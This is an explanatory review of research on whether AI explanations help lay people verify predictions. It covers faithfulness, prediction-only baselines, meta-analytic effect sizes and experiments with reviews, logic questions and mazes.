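# Explanations of AI predictions that lay people can check

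## What does it take to connect an explanation with a prediction?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its methods deal with predictions. A machine learning model takes an input, such as an X-ray, a loan application or a paragraph of text, and returns an answer, such as "fracture", "will repay" or "positive". Researchers call the answer a prediction even when it isn't about the future, because the model infers it from patterns in earlier examples and can be wrong. An explanation is information that comes with the prediction and is meant to make it understandable. The field has never agreed on a much more precise definition. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called a system interpretable if it can explain itself in terms a person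 understands, but conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive.

People can inspect some models directly, such as a short formula that adds up a few weighted factors. For more complex models, developers usually add a post-hoc method, which probes the finished model from outside, for example by changing the input and observing the output. The result is an approximate account of what mattered. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local one explains a single prediction. Studies of people making decisions with AI have mostly used local explanations.

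The people who read explanations vary widely in expertise. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, counts both laypersons and domain experts as non-technical users, such as a driver overseeing a self-driving car and a doctor using a diagnostic tool. The difference between these groups matters a lot when they check an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince an outsider while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A lay user in the strict sense has no training in machine learning and no expertise in the task. Many experiments make the lack of task expertise matter less by choosing tasks that need only common sense. Others do not study lay users at all. For example, Hase and Bansal (2020),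 in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, recruited undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved conditional probabilities.

### A misread film review

Suppose a website sorts film reviews into positive and negative with a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. Someone submits this review:

> The photography is gorgeous, the two leads are charming and the music is lovely. But the story is dull, nothing in it adds up, and I was checking my watch long before the end. Save your money.

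The classifier returns "positive". As its explanation, the website highlights the words that pushed the model towards that answer: "gorgeous", "charming" and "lovely". The answer is wrong, as anyone who reads to the end can tell. (The review is invented; Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate the same trap with a different one.)

Seeing which answer the highlights support is easy, but it connects the explanation with the prediction only weakly. Someone who saw only the three highlighted words would correctly guess that the model had answered "positive". However, an explanation can reveal the answer without showing anything about how the model reached it, a problem known as label leakage. Hase and Bansal point out that one popular method, LIME, displays the model's predicted probability as part of the explanation. Asking people to work out the model's answer from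 such a display tests little beyond their ability to read it.

Verifiability is the degree to which an explanation lets a person establish whether a prediction is correct with less effort than doing the task from scratch. The time and thought the check takes is its verification cost. Here the highlights save the reader no effort in checking "positive". The three words are in the review and they are favourable, but the same is true of many glowing reviews and quite a few damning ones. To find out which kind this is, the reader has to read the rest, and by then has classified the review unaided. The highlights may even do harm. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with highlighted beer and book reviews, and warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that a person can stop at a highlighted opening sentence and miss a negative ending.

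Finally, a reader may want to predict what the model would do with a changed review, which is called simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A person would infer that the model also answers "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled that person about the model, even though "no" is correct. The penguin question is a counterfactual input, a changed version of the original that tests whether people can predict the model's behaviour from its explanation.

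For the film review, someone might replace "Save your money" with "Go and see it", or "gorgeous" with "competent". From the highlights, a reader would expect the first edit to leave the answer unchanged and think the second might change it. The reader couldn't tell how many of the three highlighted words would have to be removed before the answer flipped. If the classifier is a language model, even these rough predictions are unreliable. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such models may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed from the text.

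Other explanations of the same wrong answer would have other strengths. Suppose the classifier counts the words in a review that appear on a list of favourable terms and those that appear on a list of unfavourable ones, then returns whichever side has more, and that the website publishes this rule. The review has three favourable words and one unfavourable word, "dull", so the classifier calls it positive. A reader who has the lists can predict the model's behaviour exactly, which makes the explanation highly simulatable. Removing "lovely" would leave the answer positive, removing all three favourable words would make it negative, and rewording "Save your money" without using listed words would change nothing. However, the rule does not settle whether the review is positive. Counting words is a poor way to treat mixed reviews, so the reader has grounds for suspicion, but still has to read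 the review to learn whether the method failed this time.

The website could instead display the reviewer's summary sentence next to the answer. "Save your money" supports the opposite of the classifier's answer, so it exposes the mistake in a second or two, provided the reader can trust the website to have picked the right sentence. But it doesn't help the reader predict what the classifier will do next, because the sentence played no part in the count. An explanation that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another, so experiments have to measure each one separately.

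### Faithful, plausible, useful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. The highlights on the film review are faithful if those three words produced the answer, and unfaithful if the model reacted instead to the word "photography", which perhaps turns up mostly in favourable reviews. They look plausible in both cases, since "gorgeous" is the sort of word a person would pick. Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They also think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge takes it for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

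Neither property guarantees that an explanation is useful. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw numerical weights are perfectly faithful, but almost nobody could predict an answer from them. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Readers grow wary of highlighted punctuation, reject more of the wrong answers and do better at the task, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

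The remaining terms describe what people do with the AI. Overreliance means accepting its answer when that answer is wrong, as when a reader glances at "gorgeous" and accepts the AI's incorrect label of positive for the review. Fok and Weld object to judging single decisions this way after the fact. They argue that someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly in deferring to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system turns out to be wrong. The objection seems fair for an individual choice. Over many decisions, though, it is still useful to know how often people accept wrong answers, as long as the rate at which they accept right ones is also reported.

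Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. For example, if a reader and a classifier each sort 80 of 100 reviews correctly on their own, and the reader sorts 88 correctly with the classifier's help, the pair has achieved complementary performance.

### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attributions score or highlight the parts of the input that influenced the answer, as the website does with its three words. Example-based explanations present similar cases, such as other reviews that the model also labelled positive. Counterfactual explanations give a small change that would have produced a different answer, such as removing all three favourable words. Concept-based explanations report the weight of broader ideas, such as "acting" or "boredom", that no single word in the input expresses. Written rationales give reasons in ordinary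 sentences. A rationale that a language model writes about its own answer is called a self-explanation, and the model may write it while working towards the answer or afterwards. People can look at any of these explanations without technical knowledge, but that does not show how well they understand each kind.

### The prediction-only baseline

To find out whether an explanation helps, an experimenter needs something to compare it with. The obvious comparison is with people who get no help, and it is the wrong one, because a person who receives an explanation normally receives the prediction too. Write H for people's accuracy alone, P for their accuracy when they see only the prediction, and E for their accuracy when they see the prediction and its explanation. Then

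E − H = (P − H) + (E − P).

The first bracket is the contribution of the prediction, and the second is the contribution of the explanation. To measure the second, researchers need a prediction-only baseline, which is a group of people who see the AI's answer without any explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it.

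In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Bansal and colleagues cite, people working alone told fake reviews from real ones 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. People who saw the AI's predictions, with highlights as explanations, reached 74.6%. The AI alone scored 87.0%, so they would have done better by copying its every answer. The gain of 23.5 percentage points over unaided people is real, but it does not by itself show whether the highlights contributed anything.

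*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that tests the parts of AI support separately. The experimenters divided 100 participants into five groups of 20 and gave them reasoning puzzles. One group had no AI support, and another saw only the AI's predicted answers. In each condition with AI support, the experimenters chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four, which means that anyone who copied it every time would score 60%. Comparing the group without AI support to the prediction-only group shows how much the predicted answers help on their own. With 20 people per group, only fairly large differences would be detectable.

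The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on the comparison group. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled results from 27 articles. People given predictions and explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but outperformed people given only predictions by just 0.09. The two figures come from partly different sets of experiments, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but they strongly suggest that most of the benefit comes from the predictions.

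Testing for complementary performance requires the same control. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw predictions without explanations were more accurate than the AI. If they had also seen explanations, a reader might have wrongly credited the explanations for their accuracy.

The baseline also has to match the explained condition in everything except the explanation. If the website displays the classifier's confidence next to its highlights, the baseline group should see the confidence too, as it did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Tests of simulatability make the same comparison but measure how well people predict the model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people guess a model's answer to a changed question, first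 knowing only its answer to the original question and then with its explanation as well. They measured what the explanation adds by the difference in accuracy between the two rounds.

### Why the matter is in dispute

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that if a system could explain its reasoning, people could verify whether it was sound, and European law has since built on a similar expectation. An Austrian customer was refused a phone contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation owed to such a customer must make it possible to understand and challenge the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output correctly and override it (European Commission, *Article 14*), and people affected by certain decisions have a right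 to "clear and meaningful explanations" (European Commission, *Article 86*). The rules for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Explanations have often fallen short of these hopes in experiments. In a study with 1,626 participants and three tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve the joint accuracy of people and AI over displaying the AI's confidence. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. Fok and Weld attribute such failures to explanations that readers cannot use to check the answer. However, Hong and Roth found that self-explanations did help people predict a language model's answers.

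## Do explanations help more than the prediction alone?

On average, explanations help only slightly more than the prediction alone. The best estimate is still the 0.09 standard deviations from Haag's meta-analysis, which statistically pooled many experiments with a total of 7,706 people. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 0.01 to 0.16.

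### How small is 0.09?

These figures are standardised mean differences. Each is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. This lets researchers combine experiments on very different tasks, but the resulting unit is hard for most readers to interpret.

Converting these effect sizes into percentage points requires a typical spread in accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021), individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With that spread, the effect of 0.09 is about one percentage point, or one more correct decision in every hundred. The top of its confidence interval is less than two points, while the advantage of 0.52 over people with no AI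 support is nearly six. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations has about a 52.5% chance of being more accurate than a randomly chosen person who saw only the prediction, which is close to the 50% expected if explanations made no difference.

A single experiment would also need almost 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. With 100 people per group, it has that chance only if the effect is about 0.4 or larger, and with 20 per group, only if it is about 0.9 or larger. Most of the experiments described below had between 20 and 100 people per group, so when one of them finds no significant benefit, the result rules out a large benefit but provides little evidence about a small one.

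The true average may be lower still. Haag graded each study's risk of bias with a standard tool that covers, for example, random assignment and selective reporting. Explanations added 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.38), and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowers the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. The paper's figures for the middle category are inconsistent, with a p-value of 0.02 beside an interval that includes zero, but they don't affect the contrast between the low-risk and high-risk studies.

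The type of explanation did not account for the differences between experiments. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions differs significantly from zero, but the three effects do not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so the analysis does not show that attributions work best. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately harmful or moderately helpful. Haag suspects that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type, which is plausible, but the analysis did not test this.

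The results vary more than chance would produce, but much of the variation comes from five of the 68 comparisons, which differ sharply from the rest. Without these five, the average stays almost the same, at 0.10, and the share of variation that chance cannot explain falls from 50% to 15%. Most of the experiments are therefore consistent with a similar, tiny benefit.

The meta-analysis covers only classification tasks, measures accuracy but not the time people took, and excludes experiments in which people had to predict the model's output. It also treats predictions shown with and without a confidence score as the same baseline. It includes only attributions, examples and counterfactuals, so it has little bearing on explanations that language models write.

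### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested such written explanations in three experiments. Two used visual puzzles in which the solver picks the panel that completes the pattern in a grid of abstract figures. The third used logic questions like those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. All participants were university students in scientific and technical subjects, who may well be better at such tasks than most lay users.

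In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle unaided, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short written rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the image most affected the prediction of a smaller, specialised network. The prediction raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Students' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 5, barely changed after the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

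The explanations had no clear effect on accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong, so the average does not hide a benefit in one case offset by harm in the other. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 33.67% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%, a difference well within chance. One weakness of the design is that people had already committed themselves twice before they saw an explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

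The second experiment, with the five groups of 20 students described earlier, avoided that problem by giving each group one kind of support from the start. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Unaided students solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no statistically significant difference among those four. Students given written explanations accepted 84.2% of the right predictions but replaced only 16.2% of the wrong ones with the correct answer. Students shown the probability that the model gave to each option accepted fewer right predictions (75.8%) and corrected more wrong ones (37.5%), although neither difference was statistically significant. The groups were not perfectly matched, because Cohen and colleagues used different models for different kinds of support and chose the ten puzzles separately for each group.

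Cohen and colleagues used the same data to calculate the score of a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option led the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have scored 69.5%, more than any group of students achieved with any kind of support.

The results were very different for the logic questions. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six. This time ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions and the written explanations. Another group saw explanations that Bansal and colleagues had adapted from a commercial LSAT guide. The table shows how often each group accepted right predictions, how often it replaced wrong predictions with the correct answer, and how accurate it was overall.

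| Shown with the AI's prediction | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the prediction-only group by 24 percentage points and was the only one to do better than the AI's own 60%. The source of the gain follows from a simple identity. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, people accept a share *A* of its right answers and they correct a share *R* of its wrong ones, then

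accuracy = *aA* + (1 − *a*)*R*.

Here *a* is 0.6. Accepting more right answers contributed 0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5), or 16 points, which is two thirds of the benefit. Correcting more wrong ones contributed the other 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5), or 8 points. Explanations that merely persuade could not have helped students correct more mistakes, but the students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

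The groups had only 20 students each, but the gap in accuracy is far too large to be an ordinary fluke. If students with ChatGPT-5's explanations were paired at random with students from any other group, they would score higher at least 70 percentage points more often than lower. For Haag's average effect, the equivalent figure is about 5 points. However, small experiments that find significant effects tend to overstate them. This one also had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether the prediction alone helped at all. The paper reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for differences between the groups in accuracy and in correcting wrong predictions. Two separate outcomes would hardly ever produce identical values, so one is probably a copying error. Separate follow-up tests support the result for accuracy, but it is less certain that the groups differed in correcting wrong predictions,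 which is the more interesting outcome for anyone who wants explanations to reveal mistakes.

### Earlier experiments, 2020 to 2022

The belief that explanations do not help became established before language models could write good ones. It comes mostly from experiments with highlights, heatmaps and simple rules.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Their average error was 10.0 years unaided and 8.4 years with the model's prediction. Some participants also saw a heatmap marking the pixels that had most influenced the model, and their average error was 8.0 years. Other groups saw the same predictions with faulty heatmaps. The average error was 8.5 years with a heatmap from a model that had learned to rely on the background of the picture, and 8.7 years with a random heatmap that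 marked areas away from the face. Errors were smaller with the better heatmaps, as one would hope, but none of the heatmap groups differed significantly from the group that saw only the prediction. With about 83 people in each group, the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year.

The participants' comments help to explain why the bad heatmaps did so little harm. Some noticed that the marked areas made no sense. One wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, but that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Participants rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for reasonableness, against 5.37 for the genuine ones. Calling the model Pat and giving it a cartoon face gave people no information about how it worked, but the average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the genuine heatmaps.

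Alufaisan and colleagues used short written descriptions of people instead of images. Their 300 participants, also online workers, judged either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The explanations were rules listing the facts that were enough to produce the model's answer, whatever the other facts were. The AI was right about incomes 84% of the time. Seeing its predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). The AI was right about reoffending only 69% of the time, and neither its predictions nor the explanations made a significant difference to people's accuracy.

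People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when it was mistaken. Explanations did not improve that sense. Of the 200 participants who had AI support, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, 10 without explanations and 4 with them.

Some earlier experiments had seemed more favourable to explanations because people who received them outperformed unaided people. Bansal and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that in nearly all of them the AI alone had done better still. When the AI alone does better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept 5 percentage points more of the AI's right answers and to correct 10 points fewer of its wrong ones. By the identity above, their accuracy rises by about 3 points if the AI is right 87% of the time, but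 falls by 1 point if it is right 60% of the time. An explanation can therefore look useful simply because it is persuasive and the AI is accurate.

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's prediction and its confidence scored 89%, higher than people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88%. The AI's support also improved people's scores on book reviews and LSAT questions, and adding explanations again made no significant further improvement.

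People's greater readiness to accept the AI's answers had two opposing effects, which the averages hid. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes themselves and learned to rely on it less. The researchers also tried highlights chosen by a human expert, and a scheme that showed evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. The scheme made people less likely to follow uncertain predictions but did not significantly improve their decisions.

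All these participants were lay people working on short tasks for modest pay. Professionals might make better use of explanations, since they know the subject and have more reason to care. Two experiments tested this with fraud analysts reviewing real card transactions. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) used an online retailer's fraud detection system, which passed uncertain cases to analysts for a decision. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. They reached drastically different conclusions from the original study and found no evidence that explanations added anything.

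Chen and Talwalkar both worked on the second experiment, which compared three popular feature-attribution methods with the model's risk score alone. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that none of the three improved the analysts' decisions. It also describes a study of matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers, which used simplified tasks and stand-in participants. Highlights from standard explanation methods made the participants more confident and their decisions significantly worse. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents improved on both the standard explanations and the score alone, though this was not strictly an explanation because it gave no information about the model.

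*Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analyses an experiment in which expert dermatologists received an AI's advice with or without an explanation. The explanation brought no improvement for these experts either. Combining the AI's predictions with judgements the doctors had made independently of it raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

### Averages and exceptions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports a similar result from a much larger set of studies, pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI support outperformed unaided people by 0.62 standard deviations when the AI explained its output (142 effect sizes) and by 0.65 when it did not (228 effect sizes). The difference is negligible, and the gain was slightly smaller with explanations.

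This is weaker evidence than Haag's, despite the larger numbers. It mostly compares experiments that included explanations with others that did not, and these may differ in their tasks, their participants and the quality of the AI. For example, if researchers tend to add explanations where the task is hard, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Still, both methods give an average close to zero, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. That is a reasonable response to the average, but the average could also be near zero if explanations helped in a few settings and did nothing, or some harm, in the others.

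The same team has since found a hint that newer systems behave differently. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Working with the AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers again compared people using AI with people working alone, so the result does not isolate the effect of the explanation. They also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments, which seems right.

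Better evidence that explanations sometimes help comes from particular tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analyses two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and the other on judging sentiment. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions in the first experiment but barely helped in the second. The re-analysis suggests they barely helped with sentiment because the explanations gave people almost no information that they couldn't already see. Anyone can tell whether a review is favourable by reading it, but most people have little idea what distinguishes a fake hotel review from a real one, so an explanation can add more.

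AI systems have also been far more accurate than people at detecting deception, so some of the improvement could come from people being more willing to accept the AI's answer, as in the calculation above. Their accuracy would still have improved, but this would not show that they had learned to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

The results on the LSAT questions are harder to dismiss, because the AI was right only 60% of the time and people corrected more of its mistakes. In the two experiments that used such questions, the kind of explanation may have made the difference. Bansal and colleagues found that expert explanations brought no significant benefit over a display of the AI's confidence, and when Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations, they did much less for accuracy than ChatGPT-5's. Bansal and colleagues had taken the explanations of correct answers from the guide and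 had written the others themselves, as arguments for each wrong option. Cohen and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT-5 to describe what every option said and how it related to the question. A reader could compare these descriptions and notice that another option fitted better than the AI's choice. However, the experiments differed in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause.

Fluent text is evidently not enough, since participants who worked on the visual puzzles gained nothing from Claude's written rationales. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who read neutral explanations outperformed the AI about as often as people who saw only its predictions, and those who read explanations written to persuade did so less often. Explanations thus provide almost no benefit in the average experiment. They do help with deceptive texts, and one small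 study suggests they help a lot with logic questions.

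## Why does an explanation that cannot be checked add so little?

Someone who always accepts an AI's answers is as accurate as the AI, and someone who always ignores them is as accurate as a person working alone. Together, the person and the AI can be more accurate than either alone only if the person has some way to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Fok and Weld therefore argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. They limit the claim to single decisions in which an AI advises and a person decides. Descriptions of a model's reasoning may still help a developer find its faults.

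### A path through a maze

The main example is a maze. The AI answers yes or no to whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, "yes" is right. If it does, the answer may be wrong, and the person solves the maze unaided. Because the person only has to solve the mazes where the AI's route fails, the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is worse at mazes than the person.

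Fok and Weld liken this to NP-complete problems, which are computing problems that no known method always solves quickly, although a proposed solution is quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. Computer scientists call the finished colouring a certificate. The comparison applies only to the gap between finding and checking a solution, since computers, unlike people, solve ordinary mazes easily.

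A certificate may work for one answer and not the other. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have a valid one. If the AI answers "no", it has no route to draw and would have to highlight something else, such as an unbroken wall that cuts off the exit.

Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the route would still be useful, because finishing it takes little work. They expect a line to the AI's chosen exit to help less when the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, because the reader still has to search for the other routes to know whether another exit is closer. Drawing the shortest route to all three exits would let the reader compare them. Fok and Weld did not test these conjectures. Even with all three routes drawn, the reader needs some trust in the AI, because they can see which line is shortest but not whether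 the AI has overlooked a shorter way to one of the exits.

The same explanation format can let a reader verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI instead highlights praise in a film review, the reader cannot confirm that the review is positive, because the rest of it may outweigh the praise. If this is right, sorting explanations by format will not show which ones help. Consistent with this, Haag's meta-analysis found no reliable difference between formats.

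If the AI had recalled the birthplace first and looked for a source afterwards, the sentence about Ulm would be an unfaithful account of how the AI reached its answer, but the reader could still use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

They also point to older research on how groups solve problems. In experiments by Laughlin and Ellis, a group could solve a mathematical puzzle if just one member had the answer and could demonstrate it to the others. One condition for demonstrating an answer is that the other members know enough to recognise a correct solution. This condition matters a great deal for lay users, because a proof that a mathematician can check in a minute does not help someone who cannot read it verify the answer.

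### Plausible but wrong, right for the wrong reason

An explanation of a model's reasoning can sometimes expose a mistake. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung, the reader has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom improve decisions.

An AI's answer can be "plausible but wrong". The model errs for a reason that looks sensible, as when favourable words lead it to misread a film review, so the explanation gives the reader no cause to doubt the answer. An answer can also be "right for the wrong reason". A patient may have cancer even though the mark highlighted on the scan is irrelevant, and a reader who rejects the diagnosis because of the mark makes a mistake that the AI did not. A more careful reader will disregard the explanation and examine the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves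 no time.

Chance also limits what an explanation can show. Two loan applicants may have identical records, yet one may repay and the other default. An explanation can show that a prediction fits the record, but not which of the two will repay. Many experiments on explanations use tasks of this kind, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

### The arithmetic of checking

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy alone. If the person recognises every right answer and every wrong one, and solves the task unaided whenever the AI is wrong, then

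team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. If people could always tell whether its answer was right, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 82% of the time with the AI (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%. So even a very poor AI is of some use, but only if people can dismiss the nine wrong answers in every ten with almost no effort.

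Real checks are fallible. Suppose people reject wrong answers at rate *d* and right answers at rate *f*, and solve the task alone after every rejection. Then

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + *afh* + (1 − *a*)*dh*.

The first term covers right answers that people accept. The second covers right answers that they reject but then find for themselves, and the third covers wrong answers that they reject and replace with right ones. Subtracting *a* shows that the team beats the AI only when

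(1 − *a*)*dh* > *af*(1 − *h*).

The left side is the share of cases in which people correct a mistake, and the right side is the share in which they replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 60%. The condition becomes 0.12*d* > 0.32*f*, so *d* must be more than about 2.7 times *f*. If the person rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, the team scores 77.6%, which is worse than the AI alone, even though the person seems a reasonable judge. If the same person rejected only 10% of the right answers, the team would score 84%.

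An explanation might also make people more suspicious of everything, or more trusting of everything. If *d* and *f* are equal, the formula reduces to

team accuracy = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dh*,

which is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the person's. The team then beats the AI only if *h* is greater than *a*, and in that case the person would have done better alone. Changing how much people trust the AI can therefore never produce complementary performance unless they also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

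The formula also suggests why an explanation that helps people notice some of the AI's mistakes may still add little to average accuracy. Suppose an explanation raises *d* by 10 percentage points over the prediction-only baseline and leaves *f* unchanged. In the example, accuracy rises by 0.12 × 10, or 1.2 points, which is close to the average benefit implied by Haag's meta-analysis. The gain is small because a fairly accurate AI rarely makes errors, and people who spot one must still find the right answer.

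All this assumes that the person working alone is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, and whether or not the person rejects its answer. In practice, the person and the AI often get the same questions wrong. Suppose the person can solve 67.5% of the questions that the AI gets right but only 30% of those it gets wrong, which is still 60% overall. Then *d* must be more than 4.3 times *f*, and even perfect checking raises the team's accuracy to only 86% instead of 92%. The formula is also best suited to questions with more than two possible answers, because when there are only two, anyone who is sure that one is wrong also knows which is right.

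### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that whether people check an AI's answer at all depends on the effort involved. They treat overreliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. Accepting the answer is effortless but risks a mistake, while checking it or solving the task oneself takes time and thought. They expect an explanation to reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier, and they suspect that in many earlier experiments it did not. For example, if an AI explains its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the ingredients, checking it means estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up, which is about as much work as estimating the whole meal.

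They tested this account in five experiments with a total of 731 online workers. Each maze had four exits, but only one could be reached. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot studies. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so a careful reader could always catch the mistake.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Drawing the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares on each side). It had no detectable effect in small mazes (10 squares) or medium ones (25 squares), although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium ones. In an unplanned analysis, people were also more accurate in the largest mazes with drawn routes than with predictions alone.

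The lack of an effect in small mazes fits the theory, since people can solve those at a glance, but the evidence that there was no effect is weak. The estimated reduction in the largest mazes was 1.7 on the statistical model's scale. In the small ones, the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from −1.7 to 2.2, so the data are compatible with a similar reduction in both.

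In the second experiment, some people saw the route as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right", instead of a line. In both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The line and the list contain the same information, so the likely reason is the extra work of applying the directions to the maze. One weakness is that the researchers did not assign people to the two formats at random. They recruited the group with written directions separately and compared it with participants from the first experiment.

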